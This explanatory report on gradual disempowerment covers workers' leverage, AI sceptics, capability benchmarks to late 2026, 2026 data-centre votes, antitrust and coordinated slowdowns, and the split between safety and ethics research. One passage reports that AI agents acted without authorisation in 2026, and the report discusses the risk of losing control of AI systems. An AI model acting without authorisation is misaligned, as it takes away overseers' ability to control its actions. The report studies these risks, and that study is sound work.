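Employment figures can show whether employers have begun to depend less on people, and for most workers this apparently has not happened, so nobody can yet use today's labour market to test what happens to democracy when people are no longer needed. The figures are also a poor measure of workers' leverage. The 11,500 striking writers were a tiny part of the American workforce but won binding limits on AI, while millions of people with steady jobs have no realistic way to strike.

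Researchers could record how long employers can keep operating during strikes and whether workers in occupations exposed to AI still win concessions. They could also check whether governments that come to rely more on taxes from AI companies spend less on schools.

The decline in hiring may reduce workers' power even if it never causes mass unemployment. Unions find it harder to fight a hiring slowdown than layoffs, because the people they would need to organise never joined the company. A firm that stops hiring beginners also ends up with fewer experienced workers, who are usually the hardest to replace in a strike.

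## How much depends on what AI can do?

Whether employers will need fewer people depends largely on how good AI becomes at the work people do now. Some of the AI industry's best-known critics think it isn't very good at that work, and that those who expect it to replace workers have believed the industry's marketing. Even if these critics are right, AI could still shift power, because a technology can do a lot of harm without working well.

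The AI Now Institute argues that the industry's present course disenfranchises people "whether or not the technology even works well". New York City spent millions of dollars on flawed AI tools under a programme called MyCity, and taxpayers lost that money regardless of what the tools did. Employers also press software engineers to produce more code with Microsoft's Copilot, which the institute thinks undercuts their skills. This can happen even if the tool is poor, as long as managers believe it is good enough.

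| Claim | What AI has to do for the claim to hold |
|---|---|
| Agencies use software to make unjust decisions | Very little (Robodebt only averaged incomes) |
| The public subsidises AI companies | Impress officials |
| Workers lose skills and standing | Look good enough to their managers |
| Owners of clouds and models gain power over customers | Be useful enough that customers keep paying |
| Employers stop needing most workers | Outperform people in most jobs, at lower cost |
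| States stop needing their citizens | Also replace soldiers, police and officials |
| Owners lose control of their own companies | Run a business so well that human managers are a handicap |

Gradual disempowerment mostly needs the last three claims, and the sceptics' case bears mainly on those.

### Products that did not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that people who discuss the dangers of AI too often take for granted that it works. Their first example is Brian Russell, a father of two who went bankrupt after Michigan's fraud software wrongly accused him. They took a public database of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They found four kinds of failure:

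- Some tasks are impossible. Nobody can tell from a face whether its owner is a criminal.
- Some systems are badly built. Idaho based a formula for disability assistance on records so poor that its developers had to throw out two-thirds of them.
- Some fail in use. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.
- Some sellers make false claims. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that did small companies' accounts, but dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

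Since Raji and her co-authors selected failures, their cases can't show how often AI fails, but they do show what critics miss by assuming that AI works. For example, if an auditor checks only that a hiring program selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, a program that chooses people at random would pass, even though it can't identify good employees.

Raji and colleagues also see a legal advantage in asking whether a product works. The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that make misleading claims, so it does not need a new theory of algorithmic justice. Product liability is less promising, since when they wrote, no American verdict had held a company liable for defective software.

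"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022) called the fear of losing control of AI extremely premature. If the danger is that AI will work too well, the paper argued, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". Safety researchers still found the paper useful. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the paper's list of AI failures in a discussion of products that don't do what people expect.

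### *The AI Con*

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at DAIR, call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, such as approving loans, sorting photographs, recommending films, translating and generating text. They argue that using one name for all of them makes the software that decides who gets benefits seem more credible because chatbots are fluent.

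Bender and Hanna think chatbots are convincing because people are used to finding a mind behind words. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built a chatbot called ELIZA that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, and he was alarmed by how quickly people attributed agency to it. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz trusted ChatGPT to find precedents for a lawsuit, and a court fined him because some of the cases did not exist. Bender and Hanna accept some well-tested, narrow uses, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan to examine closely.

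They have not softened their criticism since. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender said that AI clearly can't work the way its sellers claim, and doubted that it always improves productivity. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), she said that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both present all-powerful machines as inevitable and imminent, and that this story helps to sell the product.

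In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) disagrees with people who work on AI risk but describes them as well-meaning experts, whereas the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, refer to "AI safety" grifters. Salvaggio thinks belief in AGI is itself one of the biggest risks, because an official who expects superhuman AI within ten years may trust today's brittle systems with work they can't do. He also complains that people in the debate concentrate on stopping AGI from controlling society and avoid asking how AI companies might control it.

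### What companies gain from talk of AGI

According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for data centres and gives governments an excuse to wait. Eric Schmidt, for example, has dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so. The institute adds that such talk treats engineers as the experts on everything and nurses, who know what patients need, as passive recipients of the transformation.

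The term "AGI" is vague enough to suit many purposes. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Bender and Hanna report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of everything they invested. *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) argues that investment on this scale both requires hype and feeds it.

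Discussion of AGI also competes with other subjects for attention. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that predictions of distant catastrophe shift debate away from who holds power now. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes a keynote to AI researchers in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint. When someone objected that everyone already knew about problems like chatbot addiction, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

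None of this shows that the predictions are false. A drug company profits from saying its vaccine works, and the vaccine may still work. Some people who warn about AI also have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before saying he regretted his life's work, and Yoshua Bengio started a non-profit.

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Green, 2026) avoids this difficulty. Ben Green, who also wrote the review of human oversight policies, argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry and leaves the public less say over the technology, not because it describes AI wrongly. His argument would hold even if all the industry's claims about AI came true. He therefore recommends fighting the companies' influence rather than teaching people what AI can't do.

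### The record to late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer times with its tasks.

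In 2025 the AI Now Institute dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test of closed-ended questions. At the time, the best model solved about 5% of its hardest tier. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Progress on unfamiliar puzzles was even faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments that people can solve without instructions, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% six months later under the foundation's standard conditions.

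AI also does more of the work inside laboratories. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make those ratings, so they are much weaker evidence than the outside tests.

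### Where AI still falls short

A model that completes a long task half the time is impressive but hard to leave unsupervised. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and an AI system gets each one right 99% of the time without noticing its mistakes. It will finish the whole job correctly only about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that rises to about 90%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly affect whether an employer still needs someone to check the work.

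OpenAI's agents often still need human help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Research is harder to automate than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

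More output doesn't always mean more useful products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it.

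Businesses have had a similar experience. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Al Jazeera reported in June 2026 that Uber had spent its annual AI budget in four months. Its engineers used AI tools heavily, but the company had no strong evidence that useful features had increased in proportion to the cost.

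### Which sceptical claims have survived?

Several claims about what AI can't do now look weaker than when they were made. Salvaggio wrote that apparent improvements are often tricks of design that make users trust a system more. Such tricks may explain why a chatbot seems wiser, but friendlier wording can't make a wrong answer to a mathematics problem right. The AI Now Institute endorsed the view that AI can only reflect and remix what people have already created. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The others could contain errors, but if even a few of the new results are correct, "remixing" has to include much of what mathematicians do.

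The fear of losing control of AI no longer looks extremely premature, because the agents that acted without authorisation in 2026 were competent enough to cause trouble. The institute's claim that AI had no profitable uses and none expected soon also looks too strong, since over a third of companies report that it has had some effect on their profits.

An employer who wants to replace a translator with AI only needs to find its translations acceptable, whether or not there is a mind behind the text. Bender may still be right that there is none, and the record can't settle that question.

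Other parts of the case have held up well. A bigger model still can't detect criminality in a face, because faces don't contain that information. It can't reliably predict crime from police records that mostly show where the police have been looking. A welfare office may buy cheap software that shares only the label "AI" with GPT-6 Astra, so improvements in frontier models don't protect claimants. The institute was also right that high scores on closed questions are a poor guide to whether AI will cure cancer, and the flat profit figures suggest these scores are a poor guide to business results too.

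Misplaced trust may even get worse as AI improves. A lawyer who finds invented cases in one brief out of three will check every brief, but if she finds them in only one out of 300, she will probably stop checking.

### Why arguments about ownership survive better AI

An argument against using AI that rests only on what it can't do fails once it can do the job. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because facial recognition had confused him with a thief. Someone who objects to the technology only because it makes such mistakes would have no objection if it stopped making them. But police could then identify everyone at a protest, which might threaten freedom more than the mistakes did.

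Arguments about who owns AI usually become stronger as AI improves. Suppose a hospital employs ten radiologists for $4 million a year and rents software that helps them for $200,000. If the software is poor, the hospital can cancel the contract, so the seller has little power over the hospital. If the software becomes better than the radiologists and the hospital dismisses them, the seller could raise its price to nearly $4 million a year before rehiring them became cheaper. It could charge even more once there were no radiologists left to hire.

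Competition could keep the price down if several companies sold equally good software, or if the hospital could run an open model itself. So the argument depends on who owns the alternatives. Microsoft, unlike most hospitals, has its own. It cancelled most of its engineers' licences for Anthropic's Claude Code because of the cost, according to Al Jazeera, and directed them to its Copilot.

The AI Now Institute makes the same point about AGI, which it expects would further concentrate power in the companies that already control data and computing. Its argument about ownership therefore doesn't depend on its doubts about the technology. Bender and Hanna's complaint that a few companies are getting rich from other people's work doesn't depend on their doubts either. Greater capability would undermine the argument about ownership only if AI systems became so hard to control that their owners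 no longer had power over what the systems did.

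## Can organised people still change the course, and by what means?

Better AI leads to disempowerment only if companies and governments keep using it to replace people. People can organise to stop them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, hardly consider this possibility. He expects open conflict, whereas they describe a gradual decline.

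Jedlička's main complaint is that the gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback loops that speed a process up and none that slow it down. A company's profits and its influence over regulation, for example, can reinforce each other. But layoffs can also anger voters, who then elect a government that makes layoffs harder. He blames the omission on technological determinism, which he treats partly as a bad habit of forecasters, who extend a technical trend and assume that public attitudes will stay the same.

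He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as a door that inventors open, leaving people to decide whether to walk through it. *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Ruha Benjamin, a professor at Princeton, objected in May 2026 that utopian and dystopian stories about AI both rest on determinism.

Jedlička names several mechanisms that could redirect the spread of AI:

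- Interpretation: people act on what they believe about AI, true or not. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing.
- Mobilisation and countermobilisation: people who lose from AI organise, and so do people whose income depends on it.
- Path dependence and lock-in: early choices become hard to reverse, like Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge in 1846.
- Divergence between countries: the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and welfare systems, so AI will spread at different speeds.
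- Attachment and reactance: some people grow fond of AI companions and defend them, while others resist because they feel AI restricts their freedom.

He calls the most dramatic possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting superhuman AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. If enough people think such AI is close, they may prevent it.

The criticism is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss one brake, explicit control, at length, though they expect it to weaken. They say much less about people braking harder as they see the danger grow, possibly years before their labour stops mattering.

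### How resistance can fail

Competition is the main reason to doubt that resistance will work, since those who refuse a technology are at a disadvantage once a rival has adopted it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made this argument in September 2026 when he said a moratorium on AI would mean losing the race to China, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

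Resistance can also fail when people depend on the AI industry economically. AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that Maine's lawmakers passed a moratorium on large data centres in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Jedlička imagines such dependence on a larger scale, with employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who live off the industry forming a powerful "AI-loyalist" bloc.

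Jedlička's historical examples are not very encouraging. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effects often didn't last. Troops helped to put down both movements, at a time when governments still had to find men willing to serve. He also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anyone revolted. His paper makes a good case that the future is less predictable than the gradual scenarios suggest, but it doesn't show that organised people are likely to win.

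### The campaigns and votes of 2026

In the United States, people organised most visibly against data centres. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium. It stops new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, as Coen reported in *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). New York had attracted few of the largest data centres before the order.

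*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local data-centre measures on 3 November and favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and seven other measures, two of which were non-binding, and rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

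Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but the companies' spending clearly did not win them these votes. Spending may be more effective in elections for office. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that Leading the Future, an AI industry-funded political committee, spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had championed AI regulation in New York's legislature.

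Most of these voters were probably not trying to prevent gradual disempowerment. An organiser in Florida told Capital B that people kept raising utility bills and data centres at the door. But the same article traces the movement partly to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged xAI's data centre over its pollution and the lack of public oversight. Environmental campaigners in that tradition have long wanted a say in whether such facilities get built, which is a demand for political power.

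Polls suggest that the discontent extends beyond data centres. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Answering a poll takes little effort, though, and elections are only a slightly better test of how much people care. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). But Democrats gained seats across the country that day, so he might have won without the slogan.

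The AI Now Institute has tried to turn local opposition into a broader movement. It offers a data-centre policy toolkit, and on 19 October it held the People's AI Assembly in New York with More Perfect Union, a media organisation. AI Now's *Press* page lists coverage of an event that included Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein. Mayor Zohran Mamdani rejected the idea that AI's spread is inevitable, telling the audience that "Nothing has to be". New York had already banned AI in elementary and middle schools and AI-generated pictures in property listings, according to TechRadar's *Nothing has to be*.

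In May, DAIR helped launch the AI Resist List, a public database of campaigns around the world, sorted into resisting, refusing, reclaiming and reimagining. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes a Japanese union that asked a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages, and won a favourable settlement. In Quilicura, Chile, residents stood in for a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 questions from 68 countries. The union won an agreement from an employer, whereas the Quilicura campaign could at most change what people thought. Because the database only collects examples of resistance, it can't show how often resistance succeeds.

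### Delaying a project and gaining control

Many of the November measures will delay data centres or move them elsewhere. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, which advises developers, points out that state law often protects projects that are already approved. Several measures apply only to data centres above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. Limits on new data centres can also help other companies that already own them, because they face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

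People keep lasting control only if they can decide again after the campaign is over. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A Kansas community banned the data centres that use the most water for ten years, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

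In New York, Hochul's moratorium on data centres ends once regulators finish writing new standards. The legislature had passed its own moratorium, but its bill also contained permanent rules, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). The bill would require data centres to pay special electricity and water rates, fund community benefits, pay prevailing wages and use 90% renewable energy by 2040.

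Even if voters could permanently keep a data centre out of their town, they would not control AI's effects there, because a chatbot that runs in Texas can replace a clerk in Grove City. If enough places refuse data centres, computing will become scarcer and AI may spread more slowly, but voters still won't decide what anyone uses it for. The Japanese union's settlement covered one employer, but it came closer to letting workers decide how AI is used.

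### What each remedy acts on

Some remedies act on the people who own AI and others on the systems themselves.

| Remedy | What it mainly acts on | What it could leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Owners | Competing firms may hand decisions to AI faster |
| Public AI | Owners, by giving their customers an alternative | Public systems could also become hard to control |
| Public shareholding | Owners | The state profits when AI replaces workers |
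| Bargaining over data and work | Owners | Leverage shrinks as AI needs fewer people |
| Citizens' assemblies | The rules for owners and systems | Governments can ignore the assembly |
| Technical alignment | Systems | Obedient systems can serve a few owners |
| Coordinated slowdown | The development of systems | The leading companies may keep their lead |

In an interview with Mother Jones, B Cavello of the Aspen Institute argues for public AI. By this Cavello means open systems that people can adapt to local needs and that governments treat as infrastructure, like electricity. Cavello suggests reserving 20% of a data centre for public uses. A hospital with a good public system could then refuse a private seller's price increase.

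Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would distribute AI companies' wealth and give the public a role in managing the companies. Cavello thinks relying on public shareholding would mean "accepting defeat" on other regulation. It would also give the government a conflict of interest. If the state were entitled to 20% of a company's profits and a safety rule cut them by $10 billion, the treasury would lose $2 billion. The government would begin to resemble the oil states, though voters with a real say in the fund might hold it to account.

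In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain together over the use of their work. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to companies large enough to exploit it. If 99 of 100 newspapers covering the same events refuse to supply an AI company, the company can still buy the news from the last one. But if a single organisation bargains for all 100, the company has to pay or go without, and the newspapers can also set conditions on how it uses their reporting.

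This is a good answer for the translator who gains nothing by refusing alone, but it works only for new material, because developers already have the old. Bargaining over work has a similar limit. The Hollywood writers won their contract when studios had no good substitute for them.

Remedies aimed at owners cannot remove the danger that an AI system may not do what anyone wants. Technical alignment addresses that danger, but even if it succeeds completely and a nursing app follows its owner's instructions perfectly, Aisha will still have no say over her pay.

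### Antitrust and a coordinated slowdown

AI companies that agree to slow development may break antitrust law, which exists to make companies compete. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI, so that safety research had time to catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Nine days after Amodei's request, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paid subscribers.

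A safety agreement can be hard to distinguish from a cartel. In a hypothetical case, two developers each spend $2 billion on a new model every six months and charge subscribers $20 a month. If they agree to release only one model a year, each saves $2 billion a year, while subscribers keep paying $20 a month for an older model. The developers save this money whether or not they use the extra time to look for dangers.

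Lawyers disagree about how courts should treat such agreements. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output. Joint safety rules could also keep companies from doing more than the rules require. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on emissions technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

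Current and former antitrust officials mostly oppose an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining an exemption with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Khan, his predecessor, also thinks existing law is enough. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

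Antitrust law appears to leave room for some cooperation between AI developers on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could probably warn one another about ways to defeat their safeguards on the same basis. The statement doesn't clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them.

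A public authority could resolve most of the remaining conflict by setting the pace itself. If a law prohibited every developer from training more capable systems until they passed certain tests, the companies would not need to agree on anything and could keep competing within the limit. The limit should also apply to future rivals, and complying should not cost so much that only the largest companies can afford it.

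The American government has not done this. According to Austin, President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, then signed a voluntary accord with them that approves regular meetings on safety standards. She thinks the accord works like a soft antitrust waiver that the administration can withdraw whenever it dislikes what the companies agree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a joint standards body modelled on the one American stockbrokers use, but theirs would not answer to a federal regulator as the stockbrokers' does. On 17 November, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection.

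A national law would not restrain foreign competitors, however. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). Suppose a country gains 10 if both it and its rival slow down, 6 if it races, whatever its rival does, and nothing if it slows down alone. Slowing down is then the better bet if the country thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to slow down too. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level.

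If the payoff from racing against a slower rival were 12, the country would do better to race even if it trusted its rival completely. The argument for a voluntary slowdown therefore depends on governments valuing shared safety more than a lead. Landemore and Tang think they do, but a government that expects AI to give it a permanent military advantage may not.

Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, because rivals are unlikely to trust inspectors whom the companies hire. An assembly could make a slowdown more legitimate, especially for countries without a leading AI company. It would still need technical inspectors, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to let them in.

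### Open models and central restraint

Open models create a similar conflict. Cavello values the independence they give, because a company can withdraw access to a closed model overnight. But nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

A slowdown is easiest to enforce when a few companies have the most capable systems, but AI Now's researchers want to end that concentration. Suppose open models are eight months behind the leaders, and the leaders pause for a year. If open developers keep up their pace, they will catch up after eight months, and some may then go further. But some of them learn from the leaders' output, so the pause could slow them down too, and catching up might take longer than eight months.

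Open models may not spread power very far because, as Widder and his co-authors point out, users still need computing power. Vincent and colleagues add that the best closed models may stay ahead. A compromise that restricts some open models would therefore give up less. Governments could let developers publish most models but require independent tests before they publish the most capable ones. Public institutions could run the models that fail, under supervision, for hospitals and universities. Closed developers could lobby for a low threshold for testing to keep out competitors, so they should have no part in setting it.

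### Measures that both camps could support

People who fear AI systems and people who fear the owners of those systems can both support curbs on AI without agreeing on which danger is greater. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both called for curbs but had trouble agreeing on what they should be. WYSO reports that Sanders hoped for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

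Independent inspection of the largest developers is probably the easiest measure to agree on, provided a public body chooses the inspectors and publishes what they find. Safety researchers would learn whether developers can control their systems, and critics of corporate power would have evidence that the companies did not select. Limits on the industry's political spending would also help both groups, because the rules each wants are hard to pass if the companies can defeat the legislators who propose them.

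Both camps have reason to protect collective bargaining over AI. Antitrust law is an obstacle here too, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. American law exempts employees' unions, but it is less clear how far it protects independent contractors like Aisha. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify the rules for people who bargain over data. An antitrust exemption for collective bargaining is easier to justify than one for AI companies, because it helps people with little market power negotiate with companies that have a lot.

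Governments could also require hospitals, courts and benefits offices to keep enough trained staff to operate without their AI systems, and to test this regularly. The staff would keep some bargaining power, and the organisation could switch off a system that went wrong. This would cost money every year, and managers would be tempted to cut the staff after a few years without trouble. People would still need due process rights, since trained officials can treat them unfairly too.

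Some measures could become law now and take effect later. Cavello describes efforts by the Windfall Trust, a network of researchers and strategists, to secure commitments to policies that begin under certain conditions. For example, a law might impose a tax on AI profits to fund a basic income if the labour share falls below 50%. People who doubt that AI will replace most workers could accept this because they would expect never to pay the tax. A later legislature could repeal the law, but campaigners would have a specific promise to defend, won while employers and governments still needed them.

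## Do the two research communities compete or cooperate?

Safety researchers and critics of corporate power could support several of the same laws, but they rarely write papers together and mostly ignore each other's work. The studies that measured this compared AI safety with AI ethics, the field that examines bias, fairness and accountability in automated decisions. AI ethics overlaps only partly with the scholarship on power. Selbst, Raji and Birhane have all published at AI ethics conferences, but Cohen, Couldry and Acemoglu mostly publish elsewhere.

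### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched more than 100,000 papers from 12 computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one list, and mixed if it matched both. They labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

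They then linked every pair of co-authors, leaving out people with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of links joined authors on the same side. The published percentages fit a network with about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them. If the two sides were about the same size and people chose co-authors without regard to side, about half the links would join authors on the same side.

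The gap is probably real but smaller than Roytburg and Miller's result suggests, because their method partly produces it. If two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards both their labels, so they are likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that doesn't correct for this problem.

The keywords also sort papers crudely. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper about testing a hiring program could match both lists. This may help explain why 51% of authors with at least two papers were classified as mixed, a surprisingly high share if the two communities keep apart.

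Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. The best-connected 5% of authors (the abstract says papers) lay on 88.1% of these chains, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. It therefore mostly reflects the importance of a few prolific people in the network as a whole, rather than a special fragility in the connection between the two sides.

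Distances between authors are more informative. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

None of the 12 conferences is in law, economics or sociology, so most scholars of power would be missing from the network even if they regularly worked with safety researchers. The network also doesn't show when people learn from work by researchers they never write with.

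### Shared problems, separate papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. Half of the 3,555 papers in the comparison came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the other half were safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Kasirzadeh's own work links the two fields, since Kulveit and colleagues cite her account of accumulative risk.

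Several problems appear in both halves:

- **Explanations:** ethics researchers want a person refused a loan to learn what she could change, while safety researchers study the inside of a model to monitor and control its behaviour.
- **Tests:** both fields doubt that common tests measure what they claim to. A method meant to detect whether a model considers a sentence true, for example, may only detect whether the sentence contains a "not".
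- **Unfamiliar data:** when a model meets cases unlike those it learned from, safety researchers study how much worse it performs, and ethics researchers study whether it becomes less fair.
- **Governance:** both want better rules, but ethics researchers emphasise who is liable for harm and safety researchers emphasise whether the system is reliable.

Despite this overlap, the papers rarely discuss the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. This produced ratings for all but 19 papers.

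| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Hardly engages with it | 3,373 |
| Places its concerns alongside its own, without much discussion | 72 |
| Discusses disagreements and looks for common problems | 59 |
| Rejects its way of seeing the problem | 32 |

Of the 32 papers that reject the other field's approach, 26 came from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this category "radical confrontation" and associate it with attempts to discredit opponents. But one of their examples is a substantive objection. Raji and colleagues argue that fears of losing control presuppose that the technology works, though this argument is less convincing now than when they made it.

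The large first category doesn't show hostility either. An engineer who writes about making a robot's vision more reliable may have no reason to mention fairness. The ratings are also uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Where they differed, the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their ratings if persuaded, which partly explains the better agreement they report at the end.

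The 59 papers that look for common problems often concern values. For example, a researcher might take a safety technique for training a model on human preferences and ask whose preferences the model should learn. None of the 59 studies how to make models robust against attack, although about a fifth of the papers in the first category do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest studying how safeguards interfere with one another. For instance, some methods of reducing abusive text have made models biased against marginalised groups. This is a good subject for joint work because neither field can properly assess such a safeguard alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't argue for merging the fields, since separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry. They leave open whether people with such different philosophies could work as one community.

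### Whom Kulveit and colleagues cite

The reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment* has about 70 entries, none of them by Cohen, Citron, Pasquale, Zuboff, Couldry and Mejias, Crawford, Dubal, Elish or Acemoglu. Levy appears only as a co-author of a study of how AI affects language and social relationships, not for her work on truckers.

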